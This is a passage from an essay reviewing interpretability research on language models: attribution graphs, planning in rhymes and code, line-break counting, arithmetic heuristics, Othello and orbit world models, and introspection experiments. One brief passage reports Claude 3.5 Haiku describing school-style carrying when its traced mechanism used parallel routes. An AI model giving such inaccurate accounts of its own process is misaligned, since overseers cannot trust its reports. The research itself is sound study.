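The persona features in GPT-4o are one example of a structure that influences what a finished model writes. Researchers at Anthropic have tried to map how one such structure leads to another between a prompt and the next token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes their method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

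### How researchers draw an attribution graph

Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads and a block of artificial neurons that processes the information at each token. Most neurons are hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a second network to imitate the neuron blocks using features. For Claude 3.5 Haiku they used 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at each token on average. Replacing the neurons with these features gives a "replacement model", which is easier to interpret than the original.

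When the researchers tested this on a smaller model with 18 layers, using prompts whose next token was not too easy to guess, the replacement model's first choice of token matched the original's about half the time. So for each prompt they study, they add an error term wherever the features fail to reproduce the original activations. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which specify how much each head draws on each earlier token. The corrected version then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

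An attribution graph is a diagram of this corrected version. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the likely outputs. The strength of an arrow between two features is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight that connects them, and a feature's total input is the sum of the strengths of its incoming arrows. For example, if one feature contributes 2 (an activation of 4 times a weight of 0.5) and another contributes −3, the total is −1 and the receiving feature stays off.

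Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the nodes and arrows that matter least to the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. The researchers label each remaining feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, then group similar features by hand.

### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this by working out that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, or by using a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The Texas features and features for naming a capital then jointly promote "Austin".

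Lindsey and colleagues tested this by changing features in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the Texas features hardly changed, but the model no longer answered with a capital. They also ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified the features that represented California. When they replaced the Texas features in the Dallas prompt with these, the model answered "Sacramento".

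A memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not explain the last result, because the prompt still contained "Dallas". But the graph also has direct arrows from Dallas to Austin, so the shortcut exists alongside the two-step route. The model may therefore be both inferring the answer and remembering it.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and they warn that even these reveal only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. We therefore can't use these cases to estimate how often the model makes inferences or plans ahead.

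One gap is that the method copies the attention patterns without explaining them. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". The graph shows that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to it. In a simple model, an induction head directs attention there by matching the two occurrences of "Aunt".

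Error terms leave another gap, because nobody can interpret them and the graph doesn't show what caused them. When the researchers used scrambled spelling to ask the model for a password-stealing program, it refused. Almost every node on the words of the request was an error term, so they could not trace the refusal back to its source.

The corrected version might also reach the same output as the original by a different route. To check, the researchers made the same changes to activations in both and compared the effects. The effects were fairly similar one layer later but differed considerably more after further layers. Researchers can therefore use an attribution graph to form hypotheses, but the evidence comes from interventions on the original model. These interventions are fairly coarse, since the researchers usually change a whole group of features and use the layer where the change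 has the largest effect.

### A rhyme before the line begins

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

A model could write the second line one word at a time, choosing a rhyme only at the end, or it could choose "rabbit" first and write a line that leads there. The researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the newline token, before the model had written any of the second line, although they had expected it to improvise. The sound of "it" at the end of the first line had activated features for rhyming sounds, which in turn activated features for the two candidate words.

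When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the newline, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit", which *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) quotes as "His hunger was a powerful habit". The new line also dropped the comparison with a starving animal. The attribution graph for the word "like" helps to explain this, because the "rabbit" features in that graph promote features for making comparisons.

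The team also injected words that the model would not have chosen. They took features for "green" and "rabbit" from other poems and added them at the newline in 25 randomly chosen poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but no longer rhymes. The researchers also tried this kind of intervention at other tokens in the carrot couplet, but it had an effect only at the newline.

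These interventions are good evidence that a representation of the last word can shape the whole line. But the researchers tested one model, and they found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan the last word, or their 30 million features don't include every word it plans. Anthropic has not released the model's weights, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiment. Later researchers have looked for planning in models whose weights are public.

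### What counts as a plan?

Researchers can often predict a model's later words from its current activations. They train a probe, a simple classifier that reads one piece of information from the activations. But Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that a successful probe is not enough to show planning. If a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe can predict what it will write several steps ahead, but the task requires no plan. They set two conditions, both of which require an intervention:

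- **Forward planning:** an internal representation of a later word or idea causes the model to write it.
- **Backward planning:** the same representation causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it.

A model that reads "The capital of Texas" and continues with "is Austin" may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. The representation would then meet the first condition but probably not the second, because "is" would follow "Texas" whatever the capital was. In the carrot couplet, the "rabbit" features meet both conditions, since they affect "like" as well as the final word.

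### "A" or "an"

Hanna and Ameisen first tested whether models plan one word ahead. A model that continues "Someone who handles financial records is" has to write "an" if the next word will be "accountant", but "a" if it will be "bookkeeper". They tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights. All five usually wrote "a" where it was correct. But the two smallest wrote "a" every time, even where "an" was correct, and only the largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it.

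In the largest model, features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article, and they promoted features for writing "an". Switching off the features for the coming noun made the model worse at writing "an", and raising them to five times their usual strength corrected many cases where models had failed to write it. The same changes made almost no difference where "a" was correct. This suggests that the models write "a" by default and need to anticipate the noun only when the default is wrong.

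When the researchers amplified the "accountant" features but froze all the others, the effect on "an" became much weaker, which suggests that it depends largely on intermediate steps rather than a direct association between the two words. The model might still treat "an accountant" as one long word, but that kind of explanation is less plausible for another of their tasks, "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model has to choose between "is" and "are" before giving the number. Models with fewer than 14 billion weights could work out the number but had difficulty using it early enough to choose the verb, so they wrote things like "there are 1 dog".

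The results for rhyming couplets were mostly negative. The researchers generated 985 first lines, and the largest model completed about 60% of them with a perfect rhyme. When they weakened the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for a different one, the new rhyme appeared about 40% of the time, so the models met the condition for forward planning.

To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from lines written with and without this change, then had the model finish them while they steered it towards the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the change had altered the words in the lines without making them a better preparation for the rhyme. In the circuits the researchers traced, features for the approaching end of a line became active partway through the second line, and attention retrieved the rhyming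 sound from the end of the first line only after that. A few circuits contained something closer to a plan for a short phrase, such as a feature for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night".

### Steering rhymes in 23 models

Maar and colleagues used a method that needs less computation, so they could test 23 models with between 1 and 32 billion weights. To change a rhyme from "sick" to "pain", for example, they averaged a model's activations over 85 first lines with each rhyme and took the difference between the averages. They then added this difference to the activations at a single token, a technique known as steering. Steering at the last word of the first line changed the final rhyme in every model. Except in the models worst at rhyming, the rhyme changed about as reliably as the models normally rhymed.

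Steering also changed words in the middle of the line. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", one model normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered it towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

The change in the final rhyme is weak evidence of planning by itself. Altering the last word's activations is much like changing the prompt, and a model that improvised could still use that word when it reached the rhyme. The change in the middle of the line is better evidence, because a model that only improvised would not use the rhyme that early.

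Maar and colleagues also took the second lines that the models had written, removed the first line and the final word, and asked the models to fill in the ending. For example, a prompt might contain only "And stood for years, enduring every", which had originally ended in "trick". All the models produced a word with the original rhyme more often than expected by chance. The researchers took this as evidence that the models had written the lines to lead to their rhymes. But a model that improvised would also choose a final word that fitted the line, and that word would remain likely without the first line. So this result doesn't clearly separate planning from improvisation.

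Maar and colleagues repeated the experiment with questions whose answers need either "a" or "an". In all 23 models, steering at the question mark towards an answer such as "heart" made "a" more common and "an" less common. They conclude that implicit planning is universal and present in models with as few as 1 billion weights. Hanna and Ameisen rarely found features for the coming noun in models of about that size. The results differ partly because the two teams measured different things. A model can shift slightly towards the right article and still usually write the wrong one. Both teams agree that the evidence for planning is stronger in larger models.

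### Information that is present but unused

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the plan was at the newline. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for a similar plan there in 14 models from three families, the largest with 70 billion weights. They first trained probes on 1,000 couplets. In the larger models, a probe at the newline predicted the coming rhyme much better than a probe at the first word of the second line. As a check, they used probes to predict words eight tokens ahead in ordinary text, about the distance from the newline to the rhyme. These probes did no better than guessing from word frequency.

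The next experiment tested whether the models used this information. Ma and Rui ran a model on two first lines, such as one ending in "fright" and one ending in "fear". They then used activation patching, which meant copying the activations at one position from the second run into the first, and let the model write. If the position mattered, the model should now rhyme with "fear", and one patched line did end with "hoped that someone would appear". The table shows the share of lines that took the new rhyme when the researchers patched every layer at that position.

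| Model | Patch at the last word of line one | Patch at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 32 billion weights | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 85% | 67% |

Only the largest Gemma model used the information at the newline. In the other 13 models, patching there produced the new rhyme no more than 7% of the time. In the largest, the last word carried the rhyme in the early layers, and the newline carried it from around layer 30. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads. Maar and colleagues had also found that steering at the newline worked well in this model and in the 9-billion-weight version of Gemma 2, but had little effect in the others.

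The patching study used only five pairs of first lines, with 20 attempts at each. The difference between 67% and 7% is large enough to be credible despite the small sample, and steering with more data gave the same pattern in the three models that Ma and Rui checked. But they measured only the final rhyme. The models that did not use the newline kept using the last word of the first line, and may have done so from the start of the second line or only when producing the rhyme. The experiment therefore shows where the information about the rhyme is, but not whether the models prepared for the rhyme in the rest of the line.

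Probes can be misleading. With probes alone, researchers would have concluded that the largest Qwen and Llama models had a plan for the rhyme at the newline, because the information was there, but the models didn't use it to write their rhymes.

### Improvised rhymes and short horizons

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the line about the carrot to Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They counted something as a plan only if a feature pointed to a later word and suppressing that feature changed the next word, changed at least one word in between and removed the later word. No feature in this model met these conditions. One group of features responded to sounds like the end of "grab it", and another to expressions of compulsion such as "had to grab". Both groups affected the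 choice of "habit" only when the model reached the last word.

The same model sometimes planned when it wrote code. Nainani and colleagues took 60 short programming tasks that it could solve, and classified 13 solutions as planned and 11 as improvised. They gave the other 36 no clear label. In one planned solution, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second element. It wrote a comma after the name of the list because it was going to add an instruction containing the number 1, which in Python refers to the second element. When the researchers suppressed the features for "1", the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its test.

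Some of these labels look doubtful. In a task about tetrahedral numbers, the researchers traced the plan for a "2" in the formula to a feature at the word "find", near the start of the prompt. At that word, a transformer has access only to the text so far, which did not yet say what to find. Suppressing the feature ruined the formula, but the feature cannot have been a plan for it. Evidently, a feature can pass the test because it affects a later word for some other reason.

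Nainani and colleagues also gave the 24 classified tasks to the base model. It solved all 11 improvised tasks but only seven of the 13 planned ones. In the tetrahedral task, it had features for the correct "2" and for a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus-sign features made it write the correct formula. The researchers conclude that post-training improves a model's choice between plans but does not create the ability to plan.

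How far ahead a model computes also depends on what the task rewards. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on different kinds of sequence. They compressed the activations into short codes and measured how much the code for the prompt revealed about the code for each later token. For sentences from an artificial grammar, where most rules are local, this measure fell to about a fifth of its starting value within ten tokens.

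Another task was to find a path through a network of numbered points from a fixed start to a fixed goal. The models' activations held information about several later steps. For short paths, they held more information about the second intermediate point than the first, as we might expect if the models worked backwards from the goal. They also held information about a second correct path that the models did not write. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues note that shared information is not a direct measure of planning. Ma and Rui's result justifies this caution, because the models may not have used everything their activations contained.

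All these open models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. The studies can show that some language models plan and others improvise, but in most of the studies planning increases with model size, so their negative results are weak evidence about the largest current models.

### When to break a line

A rhyme requires a model to look beyond the next token, but the line-break task only requires it to predict the next one. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies this task in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Many documents have lines of limited width, so the model has to predict whether the next token is a word or a line break. It receives tokens as whole numbers, which don't indicate how long the tokens are on a page.

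With at most 40 characters per line, the opening of the Gettysburg Address has to break after "Four score and seven years ago our". Those words take up 34 characters, and the next word, "fathers", needs eight more, including the space before it. To predict the break, a model must work out the width from earlier lines, count the characters in the current one and compare the remaining space with the length of a word it hasn't written yet. Claude 3.5 Haiku could do this by the third line of a text for every width tested, from 15 to 150 characters.

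The researchers averaged the model's activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve that lay almost entirely within six dimensions, the finding Alexander cites. Another curve represented the line width. Some attention heads rotate one curve relative to the other so that the two curves line up when the current count is slightly below the width.

A circle gives a simplified picture of why rotation helps. Place a count of i at the angle iθ and a width of k at the angle kθ, where θ is a small fixed angle. A head that turns the count forward by 5θ and compares the two directions gets

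cos((i + 5 − k)θ)

This is greatest when k − i = 5, so the head responds most strongly when five characters remain, whatever the width of the line. If the model represented both numbers as lengths along a straight line, their product would keep growing with the count instead of peaking near the end of the line of text.

A single head is not precise enough. For example, one head gave similar outputs with five characters remaining and with 17. The model combines several heads that use different rotations, and together they distinguish all the distances that matter. In later layers, the number of characters remaining and the length of the expected next word vary in nearly perpendicular directions, so the model can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't with a single flat boundary.

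Interventions support this account. Removing the six dimensions that hold the character count greatly increased the model's loss when the next token was a line break, and otherwise had little effect. In one prompt, the line had reached 42 characters and the next word was "aluminum". Gurnee and colleagues could change whether the model broke the line by swapping in the average activations for other character counts.

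*The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* reports how such a curve develops in a small model trained to predict line breaks. Early in training, removing the dimensions for the character count had no effect. The curve then formed fairly suddenly, around the time the model began to place line breaks accurately. The training objective stayed the same throughout, as it did when Nanda's network stopped relying on memorised sums.

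### "That is still next-token prediction"

A defender of the slogan can accept all these results and reply that the models still predict the next token. This is true of their output, including Claude 3.5 Haiku's line about the rabbit.

Gemma 2 was also predicting tokens when it wrote about the crunchy habit, but it completed the couplet with a different mechanism from Claude's. Suppressing the features for the rhyming word before the line began made Claude rewrite the line, whereas suppressing the features for "habit" in Gemma left the earlier words unchanged. "It predicts the next token" is true of both models, so it gives no reason to expect this difference. We also can't determine from it whether a model answered "Austin" by first identifying Texas or by a shortcut, or whether a model that places line breaks correctly has counted the characters.

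A better reply for the defender is that planning helps a model predict text. People who write couplets often choose a rhyme in advance, so a model that already represents a likely rhyme can better predict the words that lead up to it. This explains why training on the next token could produce planning, and it is a sound reduction because it keeps the plan in the explanation.

An explanation of planning also needs to cover why so many models plan so little. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that backward planning is hard to learn and that pretraining does not reward it much. If a model predicts "a" where the text has "an", training penalises that one error but then supplies the correct "an", so the model can still go on to predict "accountant". When a model learns from text it has written itself, as in reinforcement learning, it has to continue from its own mistakes. Hanna and Ameisen expect this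 to encourage planning more, though they did not test it.

A critic might instead object to the word "planning" because the model merely predicts what it will write later. Lindsey and colleagues answer that the model represents more than one candidate, and that changing which one it favours changes the line. Their results from injecting the word "green" strengthen this answer. In different poems, the model wrote "the meadow's verdant green", "all the world is wet and green" and, for a poem about boxes of books, "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green". These lines all end in "green", but the words before it vary with the first line of the poem.

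This is a little like Bennett's animal that hunts rabbits in different ways, and it justifies saying that the injected word acts as a goal for one line. It doesn't show that the model wanted to write a good couplet, because it stopped rhyming as soon as the researchers supplied a different last word.

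## When has a closer look at the mechanism explained an ability away?

Looking inside a model can also support the deflationary view. Once people had seen ELIZA's keyword rules, they had no reason to credit it with understanding. Researchers have since found mechanisms in language models that undermine claims about how the models do arithmetic, what they have learned about the systems they predict, and what they can report about themselves. Each finding undermines a particular description of a model and leaves others intact.

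### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku gets 95 when it adds 36 and 59. Two groups of features work in parallel. One group estimates the sum, using features for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activate a feature for sums near 92. The other group finds the exact last digit, because a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a feature for sums that end in 5. Together they give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

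The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method schools teach. The attribution graph shows that it had used the two parallel routes instead. Lindsey and colleagues think the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add by a different process.

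The mechanism therefore explains away the model's description of its method, but not its ability to add. The ability is quite general. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 is also active in texts with no plus sign. In a table of astronomical measurements, it is active where a period that began at minute 6 and lasts about 39 minutes should end at minute 45. In a list of academic references, it helps the model predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

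The fact that the model doesn't carry the one doesn't show that it can't really add, since a person who works out 36 + 59 as 36 + 60 − 1 doesn't carry the one either. A critic would be right to distrust the model's account of how it got the answer, but whether that account is accurate is a separate question from whether the model can add.

### Arithmetic by many small rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, asked whether language models do arithmetic by a general procedure or by remembering answers. They studied four open models with 6 to 70 billion weights, which had to answer without writing out any working. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than either of these methods.

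For the problem "226 − 68 =", one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number. No single rule determines the answer, but many rules each add a little to the score of 158, which ends up highest.

In the smaller Llama 3 model, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to do the arithmetic, and the researchers could match 91% of these to a recognisable rule. They then removed the neurons for one type of rule at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 points on problems to which the rule applied, and by less on other problems. Removing neurons for several rules that applied to a problem reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number for rules that did not apply.

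This is much better evidence for a deflationary claim than the observation that the models predict tokens, because it identifies the rules and predicts which problems the models will do worse on when someone removes them. It refutes the claim that these models had learned a general method of calculation. Someone who has mastered column addition can apply it to numbers of any length, but we have no reason to expect rules about particular ranges and patterns to extend that far. The models also made mistakes on problems within their range, because the rules gave the correct answer slightly less support on those problems. Nikankin and colleagues had first suspected that too few rules applied to them, but on average more rules applied to them than to the problems the models got right.

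The rules concern the sizes of numbers and their remainders, and together they usually produce the right answer, so the finding does not show that the models cannot do arithmetic at all. The finding is also limited because the researchers chose the types of rule themselves. The models they studied read numbers such as 226 as single tokens, and the researchers note that a model that reads each digit as a separate token might use another method.

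### A board that the model never saw

Before the work on arithmetic, the best-known evidence that a model can learn more than surface patterns came from Othello, a game where two players place discs on a board of 64 squares. Players flip a line of their opponent's discs by trapping it between two of their own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves. It learned to continue them with legal moves, although nobody had shown it a board or told it the rules.

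The researchers then trained probes to read the contents of each square from the model's activations. Simple linear probes did badly, but more flexible ones recovered the board accurately. When the researchers changed the activations to represent a different board, the model's predicted moves changed to match. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explained why the linear probes had failed. The model records each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Linear probes trained to detect this distinction succeeded.

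Early findings suggested that the model might not work out the board by following the game move by move. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reported that a linear probe could recover the board even from a one-layer version of Othello-GPT, which has little room for a long sequence of steps. In 2024 another group, including Adam Karvonen and Can Rager, reported that Othello-GPT had also learned a bag of heuristics. One such rule might be that a disc in a corner always stays with the player who put it there, because nobody can trap it.

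The two findings are compatible. The interventions show that the model's moves depend on its representation of the board, and the heuristics explain how it computes that representation. The heuristics explain away a more flattering description, in which the model has worked out the rules of Othello and applies them to update the board after every move.

### Orbits without Newton's law

Even if a model represents the state of a system, it may not use that state when it learns something new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with planets. They begin with Johannes Kepler, who could predict the positions of planets very accurately from geometrical patterns. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation later explained those patterns and also applied to problems that the patterns could not solve.

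The researchers simulated millions of solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict where each planet would be next. It did this almost perfectly, even for solar systems it had not seen. Its R², a measure on which 1 means perfect prediction, was above 0.9999. They then trained it further, on examples of the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is

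F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The model's predictions of the force were poor. To see what law they implied, the researchers used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one of them, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not depend on distance at all. When the researchers trained a model on the true masses, positions and velocities instead, the same program recovered Newton's law for every sample.

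The planets' positions contain very little information about their masses, because a light planet and a heavy one follow practically the same orbit around a sun, even though the force on the heavy one is greater. A model that sees only positions could hardly recover the full law, so one could object that the test is unfair. But the model could have learned that the force weakens with the square of the distance, and none of the five formulas contains that pattern.

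Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on Othello. They gave every board an arbitrary label of 0 or 1, trained models on a few examples and checked how the models labelled other games. A model that relied on the board should give the same label to two games that led to the same position, and should tell different positions apart. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer scored about 0.70 on the first requirement whether or not it had been pretrained on Othello. Pretraining on Othello lowered its score on the second from 0.84 to 0.62.

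The researchers have a plausible explanation for this. When they trained models to predict the board, the predicted board was often wrong but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The models seem to group together positions that have the same legal moves, because next-token prediction only requires them to distinguish positions whose legal moves differ. Here the training objective helps explain the models' behaviour, because we can use it to predict which boards a model will confuse.

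Supporters of the world-model view still defend it. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tested seven kinds of language model, including Llama 2 and Mistral, and reported more direct evidence that they learn the board. The two sides are partly testing different things. An intervention on Othello-GPT shows that it uses the board to choose moves, but a model could do that and still not rely on the board when it learns a new task, which is what Vafa and colleagues tested.

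The work on orbits shows that predicting planets' motion well does not prove that a model has discovered the law of gravity. It does not cast doubt on the predictions themselves. Kepler's predictions were also accurate, though he lacked Newton's explanation. The model in this work was trained only on positions, whereas a large language model trained on physics textbooks could have learned Newton's law from them.

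### Where do reports of inner states come from?

When a language model writes that it is curious or afraid, its training on human text is a serious rival explanation. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), which studies such reports, acknowledges that they may draw on human self-description in the training data.

Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced such statements to their sources in two families of small open models, using 66 saved copies from pretraining and about 90,000 continuations. The standard chatbot denial of consciousness was almost absent from the pretraining text but common in the example dialogues used in post-training. Training on these dialogues made the models write as an AI by default, and preference training then suppressed claims of consciousness. Most of this self-description disappeared when Šekrst left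 out the markers that show whose turn it is to speak. When she asked one finished model for its diary, it described an ordinary human day.

Šekrst argues that a model's statement about its inner state is evidence for that state only if the statement refers to the model and depends on the state it reports. None of the models tested met both conditions, but they had at most 1.4 billion weights, and larger ones might behave differently. The conditions apply to denials of consciousness as much as to claims of it, so a critic who dismisses "I am conscious" as a product of training can't cite "I am not conscious" as evidence.

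### Injecting a concept

Researchers can test whether a model's report depends on an internal state by changing the state without changing the text. Jack Lindsey did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He told a model that researchers could inject "thoughts", asked whether it detected one, and added the pattern for a concept to its activations while it answered. When the pattern came from text in capital letters, Claude Opus 4.1 answered that it noticed an injected thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting. It reported this before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the concept.

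Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. Injections did not make it more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions where the right answer was "no".

Training on human text explains ordinary reports of feelings, and it can explain why a model is able to write "I notice an unexpected thought". But it can't explain why the model writes this only after an injection, because the prompt is the same either way. Lindsey stresses, however, that the ability is unreliable, that the models may make up further details, and that he has not shown directly that they represent their own states as thoughts. A simpler possibility is a mechanism that detects when activations are unusual for the context.

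#### Is it only a tendency to say yes?

In at least one small model, a closer look has explained away an apparent ability to detect injected thoughts. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) injected concepts into the version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. The injections raised the score for "yes" by almost exactly the same amount whether the question was about an injected thought or about whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. But a general tendency to say yes can't explain how well the model did when a concept was injected into one of ten sentences and it was asked which one. It was right up to 88% of the time, against 10% for guessing.

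Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts in two much larger open models. Among coherent answers, Qwen3 reported an injection in up to 54% of trials and Llama 3.1 in up to 32%, depending on the layer. Neither reported one in trials without an injection (30 for Qwen, 50 for Llama). At many layers, however, Qwen claimed that *another* model had received an injection as often as it reported one in itself. Even at a layer where it made that claim less often, it said 29% of the time that it detected a feeling of having hands. It reported real injections at a higher rate, so some of the effect remains after this comparison.

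Lederman and Mahowald found that neither model named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer, and that 75% of the wrong concepts Qwen named were "apple". If Qwen had partial access to the injected concept, we would expect its wrong guesses to be related to that concept. They conclude that the models detect that something unusual has happened and then guess what it was. They compare this to an influential 1977 theory by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson that people also make up explanations of their own behaviour.

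#### The circuit behind the answer

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that some later features in Gemma 3, the version with 27 billion weights, make the model answer "no" by default. An injection activates earlier features that respond to many kinds of disturbance, and these suppress the features for "no". The circuit is missing from the base model, which claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In another model, whose training stages are public, the ability to tell whether there was an injection appeared with training on preferred and rejected answers.

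Macar and colleagues also suspected that training to refuse requests had taught the models to deny having thoughts. When they removed the direction in Gemma's activations that produces refusals, detection rose from 11% to 64%, and false reports rose only from 0% to 7%.

This circuit fits the idea of an anomaly detector, but it may not detect changes to the model's activations in particular. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which they left the activations alone and used the prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights and Qwen3 with 32 billion had passed the original test, but they often reported an injected thought in these trials too. Even when the researchers added an option to attribute the effect to the prompt, the models could not tell these trials from ones with altered activations. Singh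 and colleagues point out that a program could pass the original test just by printing "my activations were altered" whenever its activations were unusually large.

Finding the altered sentence may also be easier than it sounds. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, injected a disturbance into one of nine sentences and trained a simple probe to find it. The probe was right 37% of the time even in a network with random weights, compared with 11% for guessing. Early in the pretraining of a model with 32 billion weights, the probe was right 98% of the time, while the model's own answers were no better than guesses. By the end, the model was right 90% of the time. It had learned to report something easy to read from its activations, which does not require a general ability to inspect them. The model was right only 38% of the time when the researchers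 injected the disturbance six layers later.

So the best current explanation of these experiments is deflationary, but it differs from the explanation of ordinary reports of feelings. An anomaly detector accounts for the models' detections, their poor guesses and their confusion between injections and strange prompts. This explanation replaces the claim that the models read the contents of their own thoughts, but it is compatible with the weaker claim that some of their reports depend on their internal states, since a report based on such a detector would depend on them.

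### When small changes break a performance

Many deflationary arguments do not look inside the model at all. They start from a task that the model does well, change it slightly and show that the model now fails. *Deflating Deflationism* calls this the "robustness strategy" and compares it to what a tutor might think about a student who gets good marks in his own arithmetic tests but does no better than chance in other teachers' tests. The tutor may have been reusing questions, and the student may have memorised the answers. The argument has three steps:

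1. If a model has an ability, it should do well on every kind of task for which that ability is enough.
2. The model fails on one of these tasks.
3. The ability is therefore no longer the best explanation of the model's successes, and we should be less confident that the model has it.

A failure can have causes other than a missing ability, though people often conclude from it that the ability was never there. Linguists distinguish competence, which is what someone knows, from performance, which is what they do on a given occasion. A person who knows the grammar of a language still makes mistakes when tired or distracted. A language model may fail because its text is divided into tokens, as when it is asked about the letters in "strawberry". *Deflating Deflationism* compares this to a problem with eyesight rather than with thinking.

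People also make systematic mistakes without lacking the ability in question. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although in the Bible the Ark was Noah's. After studying a list that includes "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream", people often remember seeing "sleep", which was not on the list. Psychologists do not infer that these people can't understand questions or remember words.

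Language models have made a similar mistake with an old riddle. A father dies in a car crash, his son needs an operation, and the surgeon says, "I can't operate. That boy is my son!" The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models gave this answer even when the story said the mother had died in the crash. One commentator took this as proof that AI only regurgitates. *Deflating Deflationism* suggests the models may have linked the question too quickly to a familiar answer, as people do with the Moses question.

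A critic who wants to rule out memorisation needs new questions, but nobody has a principled way to decide how different they must be from those in the training text. Changing the names in a story is probably not enough, while a very different story may require other abilities as well. The critic also has to say what the ability involves, because not every difference from human behaviour counts against it. For example, believing something that turns out to be false makes people uncomfortable, but a model could perhaps have beliefs without that discomfort.

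The argument can still work despite these replies, but it needs a rival explanation that predicts the pattern of failures, as memorisation did for the small addition network early in its training. Recognition could be such an explanation for the riddle. If the models merely recognised it, they should fail on altered versions of famous riddles but do better on equally difficult questions that do not resemble one. Finding this pattern would explain away their success on the original riddle, but not on the other questions.

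The conclusion also holds only for the model tested. GPT-4's failures with rare ciphers, for example, were not evidence about every later model. A list of a model's failures can mislead, as the *Sphex* story did, if it leaves out the changes that the model handled correctly.

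## Do claims about emergence or real understanding rely on skyhooks?

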